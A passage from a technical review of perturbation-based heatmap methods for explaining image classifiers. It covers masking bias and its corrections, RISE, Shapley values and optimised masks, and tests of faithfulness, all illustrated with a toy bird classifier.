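Here p(c) is the share of clean inputs that the network assigns to class c, and q(c) is the same share for masked inputs. The formula is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, and it equals zero if the frequencies match. For example, if a network labels half of the clean scans "healthy" but 90 per cent of the masked ones, the bias is 0.9 · ln(1.8) + 0.1 · ln(0.2), or about 0.37.

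The formula compares only totals, so the bias in this balanced example would be zero even if masking switched every "healthy" prediction to "tumour" and every "tumour" prediction to "healthy". Conversely, part of a shift in the totals can be legitimate, because a scan whose tumour is hidden may reasonably look healthy.

Jain and colleagues measured the effect in 2022 on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They blacked out 16 × 16-pixel patches and fed the images to ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. When they hid a random half of each photograph, the predictions concentrated on a few unrelated classes such as "maze", "carton" and "crossword puzzle", which scattered black squares resemble. Once a quarter of the photograph was hidden, the new labels had little to do with its contents. The labels also changed quickly when they hid the least relevant patches first, so the loss of information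 can't explain most of the effect. Filling the patches with grey or random colours gave similar results.

This bias also affects explanations. Jain and colleagues ran LIME, the surrogate method from the first section, with eight fill colours. For ResNet-50, the most important patches under one colour matched those under another barely better than random patches would have.

Vision transformers did much better. A transformer cuts the image into patches and converts each one into a list of numbers called a token. It can process any number of tokens, so researchers can hide patches by deleting their tokens. Even with large parts of the photograph missing, the transformer in the experiment kept its original label or switched to a related one. Part of the advantage came from the architecture. When Jain and colleagues blacked out the patches for the transformer too, it was still far less biased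 than ResNet-50, though more biased than with deleted tokens. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) also found vision transformers more robust to masked images than convolutional networks.

### Correcting the outputs

Masking can also distort a transformer's predictions, however. Sridhar and colleagues show a brain scan that a vision transformer correctly labels "tumour". When they black out irrelevant parts of the scan, the label changes to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. A perturbation heatmap would therefore mark the irrelevant parts as important to the diagnosis. Across the data set, masking moved predictions towards "healthy" even when it spared the central patches, where tumours are most likely.

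Their remedy, MCal, leaves the network unchanged and adjusts its logits with a linear formula:

corrected z = W·z + b

where z is the list of logits for the m classes, W is an m × m table of weights and b is a list of m offsets. To find W and b, the researcher collects pairs of clean and masked inputs. The fitting procedure then brings the corrected prediction for each masked input as close as possible to the label that the network gave the clean one. This is a convex problem, so the procedure can't get stuck in a solution that is only locally the best. Fitting took at most five seconds in a test with training sets of various sizes. Because the bias grows with the amount hidden, Sridhar and colleagues recommend a separate correction for each masking rate, such as 10 or 20 per cent.

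MCal was tested on eight medical data sets: brain scans, chest X-rays, breast tissue slides, two collections of exam questions and three tables of patient data. The models were a vision transformer for the images, the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for the questions, and XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, for the tables. MCal often reduced the bias more than retraining or changing the architecture did, without lowering accuracy on clean inputs. XGBoost's built-in handling of missing values made the bias worse on two of the three tables.

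The comparison with retraining somewhat favours MCal, because MCal had a separate correction for each masking rate, while a single retrained model was used for all of them. With only one correction, MCal usually did worse than retraining, and on the brain scans retraining reduced the bias to 0.00067.

It is less clear whether a heatmap made with MCal still explains the original network. Sridhar and colleagues write that MCal "fundamentally alters" the classifier, and they intend the corrected version for use. If a hospital runs that version, the heatmap describes the system that makes the diagnoses, but if it keeps the original and uses MCal only to draw the maps, they describe a slightly different system. That system is probably closer to the original than a retrained network would be, since MCal leaves everything up to the logits unchanged.

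The fitting target is a second reason for caution, because MCal learns to give the clean label even when the mask covers the evidence for it. If the only tumour in a scan is hidden, "healthy" would be a reasonable answer, but the target is still "tumour". The correction could therefore hide some real effects along with the false ones. Sridhar and colleagues report that corrected models are less sensitive to losing the most important parts of the input. They count this as robustness, but overcorrection would also produce it.

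MCal also can't repair the blank map in the bird example. With the water-like fill, all three altered copies score 0.90, and MCal receives only the outputs, so it has to treat the copies alike.

### What the other remedies require

Retraining adds masked images to the training data. When Jain and colleagues trained a new ResNet-50 with half of the patches blacked out, most of the bias disappeared. Training took about 20 hours on four graphics processors. Retraining produces a different network with the same architecture, so an explanation of it may not hold for the original. The retrained network can also still use clues in the mask. Balasubramanian and Feizi found that a ResNet-50 that had seen grey patches during training still used the outlines of masks to recognise sunglasses.

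Their own method, layer masking, keeps the original weights. It sends the mask through the network together with the image, so that each layer ignores the hidden region:

1. Before a layer applies its filters, the method extends the visible region outwards by a few pixels, using averages of neighbouring values. This prevents the filters from detecting a false edge.
2. The layer computes its output as usual.
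3. The method updates the mask so that every output value that depends on at least one visible pixel counts as visible. It sets the rest to zero before the next layer.
4. Near the end, where the network averages over the whole image, the method averages over the visible area only.

With layer masking, ResNet-50 was still over 70 per cent accurate on ImageNet after half of the 16 × 16 patches were removed at random. Averaged over all amounts of masking, its accuracy was 0.58 with layer masking, 0.24 with grey and 0.18 with black. An unmasked image passes through unchanged, so the method alters the network's behaviour only where the researcher has masked something. But it requires white-box access, and the user must write a masked version of every type of layer.

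*Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem* proposes using a separate detector, trained on the same data as the classifier, to estimate how much each altered image resembles the training images. The method multiplies the classifier's score by this estimate, so unfamiliar images with overconfident predictions have less influence on the map. The user needs the training data, which the provider of a commercial model may not share.

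| Remedy | Access to the network | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Simple fill | Queries | Knowing which values resemble a class |
| Generated fill or averaging | Queries | A generator suited to the subject |
| Weighting by familiarity | Queries | Training data and a detector |
| MCal | Logits or probabilities for every class | Many pairs of clean and masked inputs |
| Deleting tokens | Internal computation of a transformer | None |
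| Layer masking | Internal computation of a convolutional network | A masked version of each layer |
| Retraining | Permission to train the network | Training data and computing time |

With only query access, the precaution that needs the fewest extra queries is to repeat the map with a clearly different fill, such as a blur if the first was plain grey. This roughly doubles the number of queries. If a region's importance disappears or changes sign, its importance in the first map was at least partly due to the fill. Agreement between the maps is less informative because both fills can cause the same error. For example, the toy bird's head has zero importance with both the neutral fill and the water-like one.

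## Hiding many parts at once: random masks, Shapley values and optimised masks

Hiding several parts at once can correct the zeros that occlusion gives the toy bird's head and body, but a researcher rarely knows in advance which parts to combine. Random-mask methods average over a sample of combinations. Shapley values are also averages, with weights from game theory. Mask optimisation instead searches for a single combination with a large effect.

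### Random masks

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, define the importance of a pixel as the average score of the masked images in which that pixel is visible:

S(u) = E[f(x masked by M) | M(u) = 1]

Here M is a random mask, and M(u) = 1 means that pixel u is visible. The score tends to be high when important pixels are visible, so those pixels get high averages. RISE stands for Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation.

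Hiding each pixel independently would work badly. Small scattered changes can make a network's score jump, and the 50,176 pixels of a 224 × 224 image allow too many combinations for any sample to cover well. RISE therefore uses coarse masks:

1. Draw a grid of 7 × 7 cells and make each cell visible with probability p = 0.5.
2. Enlarge the grid to 256 × 256 pixels, with gradual transitions between cells.
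3. Cut a 224 × 224 window out of it at a random position, so that the cell borders fall in different places each time.
4. Multiply the photograph by the mask, which dims the hidden areas, and record the network's score.
5. Repeat with N masks and calculate S(u) ≈ (1/(N·p)) · Σ_k f(x masked by M_k) · M_k(u).

The finished map is a sum of the masks, each weighted by its score. Covert and colleagues point out that this sum equals the average in the definition only if one ignores the enlargement of the masks, which leaves some pixels partly visible. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50. At Clarifai's price, a map would cost $12.80 for VGG-16 and $25.60 for ResNet-50.

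In the bird example, with each part visible half the time, the averages are:

| Part | Average score when visible | Average score when hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Body | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Water | 0.75 | 0.55 |

The first column is the RISE map. It correctly ranks the head and the body above the water, because the body is hidden in half of the masks that show the head, and in those masks the head adds its full 0.60. The values are harder to interpret, because even a patch of sky that the classifier ignores would get 0.65, the average over all masks. A RISE value shows an effect only after the researcher subtracts that average, which leaves 0.15 for the head, 0.15 for the body and 0.10 for the water.

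The ranking also depends on p. If each part is visible 90 per cent of the time, the head and the body each get 0.88 and the water gets 0.894, so RISE wrongly ranks the water first, as occlusion did. This happens because when one half of the bird is hidden, the other half is usually visible and keeps the score high. In this example, the water ranks first above p = 2/3.

Petsiuk and colleagues show how such a map can help explain a mistake. ResNet-50 predicted "cow" for a photograph of several sheep, and the map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. The researchers suspect that the training data contained few black sheep.

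They also tested the maps by removing pixels from ImageNet photographs, from most to least important. As the pixels were removed, ResNet-50's probability for the predicted class averaged 0.108 with RISE and 0.142 with occlusion. A lower average means the map ranked important pixels higher. But RISE used 8,000 runs per map, while occlusion, with a 64-pixel patch and a stride of 8, used 441. This agrees with Pihlgren and Främling's finding that much of the gain from hiding combinations comes from the extra runs.

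Petsiuk and colleagues acknowledge that a map can be noisy even with 8,000 masks, especially when the picture contains objects of different sizes. Some of the noise arises because the formula divides by the expected number of masks that show a pixel instead of the actual number. With 8,000 masks, the expected number is 4,000, and the actual number typically differs from it by about 45, or 1.1 per cent. A pixel that happened to be visible more often therefore looks more important even if the score never changes. Dividing by the actual number removes this part of the noise.

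Brunke, Agrawal and George (2021), in *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison*, ran RISE three times on each of 1,000 photographs, with separate sets of 32,768 masks. The three maps converged for only 389 photographs. They chose the convergence threshold partly by eye, so the exact share means little, but many maps still differed between runs even with four times the recommended number of masks. For a photograph of goldfish, the maps agreed at p = 0.1 but not at 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. Changing the grid size or the fill also changed the maps. The map for a bird emphasised its left wing with one fill and its feet with another.

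A user can check for this noise by computing the map twice with different random masks. This doubles the computation, and it can't reveal errors that both maps share, such as those caused by the fill.

### Shapley values

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the proceeds of a joint project among its participants. When the method is used to make a heatmap, the participants are the parts of the image, and the proceeds are the rise in the score between the fully hidden image and the fully visible one. The method reveals the parts one at a time, credits each with the change in the score when it appears, and averages each part's credit over all possible orders.

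The three parts of the bird example can appear in six orders:

| Order | Head | Body | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head, body, water | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Head, water, body | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Water, head, body | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Body, head, water | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Body, water, head | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Water, body, head | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

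Whichever half of the bird appears first gets the whole 0.60, and each half comes first in three of the six orders. The averages add up to 0.80, the difference between 0.90 and 0.10.

Many orders share the same intermediate steps, so it is shorter to write the value as a sum over combinations:

φ_i = Σ_S [s!(n − s − 1)!/n!] · [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where n is the number of parts, S runs over all combinations that lack part i, s is the number of parts in S, and v(S) is the score when only those parts are visible. For three parts, the weight in the first bracket is 1/3 if no other part is visible, 1/6 for each combination with one other part, and 1/3 if both others are visible. The head therefore gets 0.60/3 for appearing first and 0.60/6 for appearing after the water, which makes 0.30.

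Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced the name SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) for Shapley values used in this way. They consider explanations that start from a base value and add one number for each visible part, and they prove that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions:

- Local accuracy: the base value and the importance values add up to the score of the original input.
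- Missingness: a part that is absent from the original input gets zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a part contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its value does not fall.

Occlusion violates local accuracy in the bird example, because the base value of 0.10 and the importance values of 0, 0 and 0.20 add up to 0.30 instead of 0.90.

The exact calculation needs the scores of all 2^n combinations, so in practice people estimate the values. The simplest way is to draw random orders. Each order of 50 superpixels takes 49 runs, plus two runs that all orders share, one for the fully hidden image and one for the full image. A hundred orders take 4,902 runs, or about $15.70 at Clarifai's price. In the bird example, the estimate for the head would have a standard error of 0.03 after a hundred orders, because its credit is 0.60 in half of the orders and zero in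 the rest. The estimate for the water would be exact after one order, because its contribution never varies. The number of runs needed depends on how strongly the parts interact.

Lundberg and Lee's own method, KernelSHAP, estimates all the values together. It fits a linear formula to the scores of masked inputs, as LIME does, but gives each combination the weight

w(S) = (n − 1) / [C(n, s) · s · (n − s)]

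where C(n, s) is the number of combinations with s visible parts. The weight is infinite for the fully hidden and the full image, which forces the formula to match both. With 50 parts, the combinations that show a single part have a total weight of 1, the same as those that hide a single part. The far more numerous combinations that show 25 parts share a total weight of 0.08. Lundberg and Lee prove that a fit to all the combinations gives exactly the Shapley values. With a sample of combinations it gives an estimate, and in their experiments KernelSHAP needed fewer runs than random orders for similar accuracy.

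For the toy bird, the fitted formula is 0.10 + 0.30·H + 0.30·B + 0.20·W. It is correct for four of the eight combinations. It predicts 0.40 for the head alone, where the score is 0.70, and 0.60 for the head with the water, where the score is 0.90. It makes the same errors for the two combinations that show the body without the head. Shapley values divide the total exactly, but adding up some of them can poorly predict the network's score when only those parts are shown.

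### Marginal and conditional filling

Lundberg and Lee's proof applies once v(S) has a definition, and the definition must state what a hidden part could have been. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, argue that different definitions give such different results that the uniqueness of Shapley values becomes meaningless. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* distinguishes three common definitions:

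- Single reference: replace the hidden parts with fixed values, such as grey.
- Marginal: replace them with values drawn from the data without regard to the visible parts, and average the scores.
- Conditional: draw only values that fit the visible parts, and average the scores.

Papers also call the marginal version "interventional" and the conditional one "observational". The two agree in general only if the features are independent. For photographs, patches from unrelated images approximate the marginal version, and a good inpainting model approximates the conditional one.

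The conditional version can credit a feature that the model never uses. Suppose the toy classifier sees only photographs with a bird in them, so its score is 0.70 + 0.20·W. Half of the photographs show a lake with reeds, and the other half show neither. The classifier ignores the reeds. For a photograph with both, the values of v are:

| Known features | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.80 |
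| Water | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Reeds | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Water and reeds | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The marginal Shapley values are 0.10 for the water and zero for the reeds. The conditional values are 0.05 each, because knowing about the reeds is enough to predict the water. To give the reeds no credit, the marginal version has to use photographs of reeds without a lake, which never occur in the data and for which a real network's score might be erratic.

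Sundararajan and Najmi observed the same effect in a linear model of diabetes, trained on data from 442 patients. The model used three of the ten variables, but the conditional method gave non-zero values to the other seven. Replacing hidden variables with a single reference gave each of those seven a value of zero.

They also found that estimating the conditional version directly from a data set can give every variable the same credit, whatever the model does. If no two patients in the data share a blood pressure, weight or any other measurement, any one measurement identifies the patient. The first variable in every order then gets all the credit, and averaging over the orders divides it equally. Treating similar measurements as equal avoids this, but it is unclear how similar they need to be. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) concludes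 more broadly that the conditional version requires a good deal of extra modelling of relationships in the data that the explained model may not have captured.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the choice should depend on the purpose. In its first example, a bank wants to tell loan applicants what to change. The researchers trained a logistic regression to predict defaults, then set up to ten of each applicant's features to their average values, in order of importance. The marginal order lowered the predicted risk much faster. This follows almost directly from the arithmetic, since a feature's marginal value in a linear model is the change from setting it to its average. The result is also weak evidence about real applicants, who often can't change one circumstance without changing others.

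In their second example, Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a linear model that ignores many features, then ranked the genes by importance. They found more of the 40 with the conditional ranking. A gene that the model ignores may still matter if its activity is correlated with that of a gene the model uses, and a biologist looking for candidates to test wants to see both.

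The conditional version is more controversial in checks for discrimination. Chen and colleagues suggest that it can expose a model that depends on a protected characteristic indirectly, through correlated features. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that an auditor may conclude from the same value that the model uses the characteristic itself. Both can happen because a conditional value doesn't distinguish a feature the model uses from one that merely predicts something the model uses. Chen and colleagues note that a correlation analysis can also find features that act as proxies for a protected characteristic.

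The marginal version is usually better for finding out what a network uses, which Chen and colleagues agree is the goal in most applications. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version but simplified the computation by assuming that features are independent, which in effect gives the marginal version. According to *shapr* (2025), a paper on software for conditional values, marginal values remain very common because they are much simpler to compute, although they can mislead when features depend strongly on one another. A SHAP plot should therefore be labelled with the version it shows.

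### Optimised masks

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, replace the average with a search for one mask. In their "deletion game", the aim is to lower the score as much as possible while hiding as little as possible. The search minimises

λ₁ · (hidden area) + λ₂ · (roughness of the mask) + f(x masked by m)

where each value of the mask m lies between 0 (hidden) and 1 (visible). Roughness adds up the differences between neighbouring mask values, raised to the third power. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how heavily the search penalises size and roughness. In the opposite "preservation game", the search keeps the score high while leaving as little as possible visible.

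At each step, the algorithm computes how changing each mask value would affect the total, then adjusts all the values slightly. For the network GoogLeNet, Fong and Vedaldi used a 28 × 28 mask, enlarged to the size of the image, with blur as the fill. The search took 300 steps, each with one forward and one backward pass. This is far less computation than RISE needs, but the backward pass requires white-box access, even though the paper's title refers to "black boxes".

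One of Fong and Vedaldi's masks for "chocolate sauce" covered a spoon. Hiding the spoon lowered the score more than hiding the jar of sauce did. They looked at some of the training photographs for that class, which appeared to contain more spoons than jars.

The main danger is that the search finds a flaw in the network instead of important evidence. Neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples, inputs with small, carefully chosen changes that cause a wrong answer. A search that may change the image in any way to lower the score is likely to find such changes. Without safeguards, one of Fong and Vedaldi's masks had swirls along the rim of a cup. Another, for a photograph of a pole, left the pole visible and had sharp marks in the sky. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, show an almost invisible mask that stopped a classifier from recognising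 a tabby cat.

The roughness penalty and the coarse mask make such patterns harder to form. Fong and Vedaldi also shift the mask by a few pixels at random during the search, so that a pattern that works in only one exact position has no advantage. To check the results, they simplified the finished masks into plain shapes and applied them to 5,000 photographs, filling the masked regions with blur, a constant colour or noise. The scores still fell quickly with all three fills. An adversarial pattern would probably not have had this effect after being simplified, so this is good evidence that most of the masks marked parts of the image that the network relied on.

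The size penalty causes a different problem, which the bird example shows. Suppose there is no roughness penalty and each hidden part costs λ. The search then compares these totals:

| Hidden parts | Score | Total, λ = 0.10 | Total, λ = 0.25 | Total, λ = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | **0.90** |
| Water | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.10 |
| Head and body | 0.30 | 0.50 | **0.80** | 1.10 |
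| All three | 0.10 | **0.40** | 0.85 | 1.30 |

The best mask hides everything, only the bird, or nothing, depending on λ. We can't determine the right λ from the image, because the formula adds quantities with different units.

The table also shows how a search can get stuck. At λ = 0.25, hiding any single part of the full picture makes the total worse, so a search that starts there and changes one part at a time never reaches the best mask. Fong and Vedaldi start from a circular mask that already suppresses nearly all of the score, which probably helps avoid this.

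### Fixing the size of the mask

Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, remove the trade-off by fixing the visible area in advance. For each area a, the search finds the smooth mask that gives the highest score:

m_a = the mask of area a that maximises f(x masked by m)

The smallest area that reaches a chosen score f₀ is then

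a* = min{a : f(x masked by m_a) ≥ f₀}

To enforce the area, the method sorts all the mask values and penalises any difference from a list with the right number of zeros followed by ones. This penalty still has a weight, but it is so large that the mask has to match the area almost exactly, and the weight's precise value has little effect. The method builds the mask in a way that makes it smooth, so it needs no penalty for smoothness.

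Fong and colleagues tried six areas from 5 to 80 per cent of the image, with 1,600 steps for each, for a total of 9,600 forward and backward passes. In one example, showing about 15 per cent of a photograph of a porcupine gave a higher score than showing all of it. For 98.45 per cent of ImageNet photographs, the score never fell as the visible area grew towards a*.

In principle, a* is the smallest area at which a mask from the same family can reach f₀. But the search tests only a few areas and may miss the best mask for each, so the value it finds is an upper estimate of that minimum.

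The answer also depends on f₀. In the bird example, showing only the head or only the body gives a score of 0.70, the most that any single part can give. Showing either one with the water gives the full score of 0.90. The answer therefore includes the water if f₀ is 0.90, as Fong and colleagues would set it, but not if f₀ is 0.70.

### Sufficient and necessary regions

Dabkowski and Gal distinguish the smallest sufficient region, which is enough on its own for a confident classification, from the smallest destroying region, whose removal prevents one. In the bird example, the head alone gives a score of 0.70, so it is sufficient if that score counts as confident. Preventing a confident classification requires removing both the head and the body, which leaves a score of 0.30. The destroying region is necessary only as a whole, because the classifier is still confident when only one of the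 two parts is removed.

Dabkowski and Gal found the same difference in a photograph of seals. The sufficient region contained part of one seal's face, including the whiskers, and the classifier was still over 90 per cent confident. The destroying region was much larger.

They recommend a mask that gives a high score when only the marked region is visible and a low score when that region is missing. For the toy bird, that mask would cover the head and the body. Dabkowski and Gal also trained a second network to produce such masks in one pass, at more than a hundred images per second. Early in training, it ignored the requested class and marked the most prominent object. To correct this, they requested a class that wasn't in the picture 30 per cent of the time, and rewarded an empty mask in those cases. A risk of using a second network is that it can learn to outline objects and produce convincing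 masks that don't reflect what the classifier uses.

SEAMS, which Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) present in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, looks for sufficient regions in a different way. It tries to keep the output the same instead of making the score as high as possible:

loss = average of ‖g(masked image) − g(x)‖² + 2.0 · α

Here g is the output to preserve, which can be a class probability or the list of numbers that the network uses internally to represent the image. The search adjusts both the mask and α, which limits the visible area. The fill for a hidden pixel combines a strongly distorted copy of the photograph, with weight α, and a heavily blurred copy, with weight 1 − α. The algorithm also rotates, crops and recolours the masked image at random, so that the mask can't depend on one exact arrangement of pixels.

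The standard setting takes 2,000 steps, or about 40 seconds per image. For a benchmark, Trędowicz and colleagues used 500 steps with 6,000 forward and backward passes. They kept the 10 per cent of pixels that each method ranked highest and filled in the rest from neighbouring pixels. A vision transformer gave the correct class an average probability of 74.2 per cent with SEAMS, compared with 23.7 per cent with extremal perturbations. The test favours SEAMS, which optimises for nearly the same thing. On a subset of 100 images, 50 steps did better than 500, because a longer search leaves fewer pixels with a meaningful rank.

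Trędowicz and colleagues caution that a SEAMS region is sufficient only together with its fill. When the goal was to preserve a class probability, the final α averaged below 2 per cent, so the fill was almost entirely the blurred photograph and still gave the network the rough colours and layout of the whole scene.

The same photographs gave very different masks for a vision transformer and a convolutional network. Their overlap (shared area divided by combined area) averaged 0.13, compared with about 0.6 between repeated searches on one network. Most of the difference therefore comes from the networks rather than the search, and knowing a sufficient region for one network is little help in predicting a sufficient region for the other.

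### What the maps show about interactions

In the bird example, either half of the bird is enough. In the altered version from the section on occlusion, with min(H, B) in place of max(H, B), the classifier needs both halves. The methods differ in whether they can tell these two rules apart:

| Method | Either half is enough | Both halves are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion (head, body, water) | 0.00, 0.00, 0.20 | 0.60, 0.60, 0.20 |
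| RISE at p = 0.5, minus the average | 0.15, 0.15, 0.10 | 0.15, 0.15, 0.10 |
| Shapley values | 0.30, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.30, 0.30, 0.20 |
| Smallest region that keeps 0.70 | Head or body | Head and body |
| Smallest region whose loss leaves 0.30 | Head and body | Head or body |

RISE and Shapley values find the bird in both cases but give identical maps for opposite rules. Both methods split the joint effect of the head and the body equally between them, so the map doesn't show whether either part is enough on its own or both are needed.

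The two optimised regions do show the difference if the user computes both. A single sufficient region can mislead because the search returns one answer even when several exist. In photographs with many objects of the same kind, such as a basket of strawberries, SEAMS tends to mark only one or a few. Trędowicz and colleagues regard this as correct, since one strawberry is enough. But a reader who sees only the toy bird's head marked may conclude that the classifier ignores the body. Repeating the search won't reliably correct this, because it often returns much the same region. A better check is to hide the region it found and search again. With the head hidden, the classifier still gives 0.70 from the body alone.

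Comparing occlusion with Shapley values is a check that takes less computation. It needs only one extra run for each part and no white-box access. The head's occlusion value is below its Shapley value when either half is enough (0.00 against 0.30) and above it when both are needed (0.60 against 0.30). If parts interact only in pairs, the gap is half the sum of the interactions that involve the part, so a part that can replace one neighbour but depends on another may show no gap.

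## Testing whether a heatmap reflects the network

A heatmap is faithful if it marks what the network uses. Nobody can check this directly on a real network. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that anyone who already knew which features mattered would not need the map. The available tests are therefore indirect. A practitioner would normally compare several maps first, then run tests that alter the network or the image.

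### Comparing several maps

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. They mainly compared the top features, their order and their signs. All but one thought that importance values were not comparable between methods.

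Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into six measures of agreement. The simplest is

feature agreement = (number of features in both top-k lists) / k

Stricter versions also require the same rank, the same sign, or both. Another measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for opposite ones.

In the bird example, occlusion assigns scores of 0, 0 and 0.20 to the head, body and water, while their Shapley values are 0.30, 0.30 and 0.20. The two methods rank different parts highest, so their feature agreement for k = 1 is zero, and their rank correlation is −1. Both sets of values are correct. They differ because the head and body can substitute for each other, so hiding only one leaves the network's score unchanged.

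Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on tables, news articles and photographs. For a network that sorted the articles by topic, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90, but the correlation between two gradient methods, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, was only 0.001. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a plain image to the photograph, while SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the photograph.

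This doesn't show that perturbation maps are more reliable. LIME and KernelSHAP work in much the same way, so they are likely to share errors. The gradient methods had to rank tens of thousands of single pixels, where tiny differences change the order.

Practitioners have no established way to choose between conflicting explanations. Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of explanations to 25 researchers and data scientists and asked which one they would rely on. In 86 per cent of the answers, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. They chose KernelSHAP most often, but that is not evidence that it is faithful.

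### Randomising the weights

A map can look convincing without depending on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, test for this as follows:

1. Make a map with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the last layer with random values and make the map again.
3. Continue towards the input, one layer or block at a time, until nothing learned remains.
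4. Compare each new map with the original.

If a map hardly changes when the network's weights are randomized, it is useless for finding errors in the network. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but those from Guided Backpropagation stayed almost the same. This gradient method discards negative values as it works back through the network. Its maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no network. A map that sharply outlines a bird is therefore weak evidence that the classifier uses the bird.

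Adebayo and colleagues also trained a network on data with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. The network had learned no real connection between images and labels, but its Guided Backpropagation map of a handwritten zero still gave positive importance to most of the digit.

The result can depend on how the tester compares the maps. When Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights in several blocks of layers, the outline of a bird remained visible in the Integrated Gradients map. The map's rank correlation with the original stayed high when they ignored the signs of the values, but fell to about zero when they kept the signs.

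Whether a method passes can also depend on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tests on pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both passed. One possible reason for the different result is that a picture with a single object leaves little else for a map to outline, whatever the network has learned.

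Perturbation methods pass almost automatically because they calculate the map from the network's outputs, which change when the weights are randomized. In *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021), every method in the comparison passed on a synthetic data set. A pass does not rule out errors caused by the fill. For example, the bird map with the water-like fill depends entirely on the classifier's scores but is still wrong about the water. A failure would be more informative, since it would suggest that the software has a fault or that the map mainly follows the superpixel borders.

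### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk and colleagues compared RISE with occlusion using a deletion test, which removes pixels from most to least important. The area under the deletion curve is the average score during the removal, so lower is better. An insertion curve starts with only the fill and adds the most important parts first, so a higher area is better.

In the bird example, Shapley values put the head and the body first, while occlusion puts the water first:

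| Parts removed | Shapley order: head, body, water | Occlusion order: water, head, body |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| One | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Two | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| All three | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Area | 0.57 | 0.63 |

The area is the average height of the straight lines that connect the scores. For the Shapley order, the three lines have average heights of 0.90, 0.60 and 0.20, so the area is 1.70/3 = 0.57. The average over all six possible orders is 0.63, so the occlusion order does no better here than a random one. The insertion areas also favour Shapley values, at 0.63 compared with 0.57 for occlusion.

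The result depends on how much the tester removes. When only one part is removed, occlusion does better, with a lower score of 0.70 against 0.90. The curves also test only the order in which a method ranks the parts. If the toy classifier needed both the head and the body, occlusion and Shapley values would give different numbers but rank the parts alike, so both curves would have an area of 0.37.

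The fill also strongly affects test results on real networks. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) tested more than 15 heatmap methods on ResNet-50 with over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. They repeated the deletion test with 11 fills, including constant colours, noise and shuffled pixels, and the ranking of the methods changed with the fill. Someone promoting a particular method could therefore look for a fill that favours it.

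Insertion rankings were much more stable, but Picard and colleagues do not take this to mean they are reliable. They measured how unfamiliar each altered image was by comparing the network's internal representation of it with that of the closest training image. About 80 per cent of the insertion score came from images that were clearly out-of-distribution, while about 80 per cent of the deletion score came from images closer to the training data. They suggest that insertion mainly rewards maps that quickly make the image look familiar again. This is plausible because every insertion test starts with an image made entirely of fill, but the stability could have other causes. On a vision transformer, insertion rankings depended more on the fill.

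### Why the fill decides which map wins

The dependence on the fill appears even in a linear model, where every pixel has a fixed weight and there are no interactions:

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

Replacing pixel i with a constant c lowers the score by wᵢ(xᵢ − c). The best deletion order starts with the pixel that causes the largest drop, so it depends on c. Suppose pixel A has weight 1 and value 0.9, and pixel B has weight 2 and value 0.5. If c is 0, replacing A lowers the score by 0.9 and replacing B lowers it by 1.0, so B should come first. If c is 0.4, the drops are 0.5 and 0.2, so A should come first.

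Picard and colleagues prove that when the fill is zero, the best order follows wᵢxᵢ. On a linear model, occlusion, RISE, Integrated Gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input all give this order. Plain gradients give a different order because they equal the weights alone.

Another of their propositions states that plain gradients and SmoothGrad are optimal for a test that adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each pixel. The order seems to be reversed. The noise averages 0.5, so adding it to a pixel with a positive weight raises the score, and the lowest area comes from starting with the smallest weights. The general conclusion still holds, because the best order depends only on the weights in this test but also depends on the pixel values when the fill is zero.

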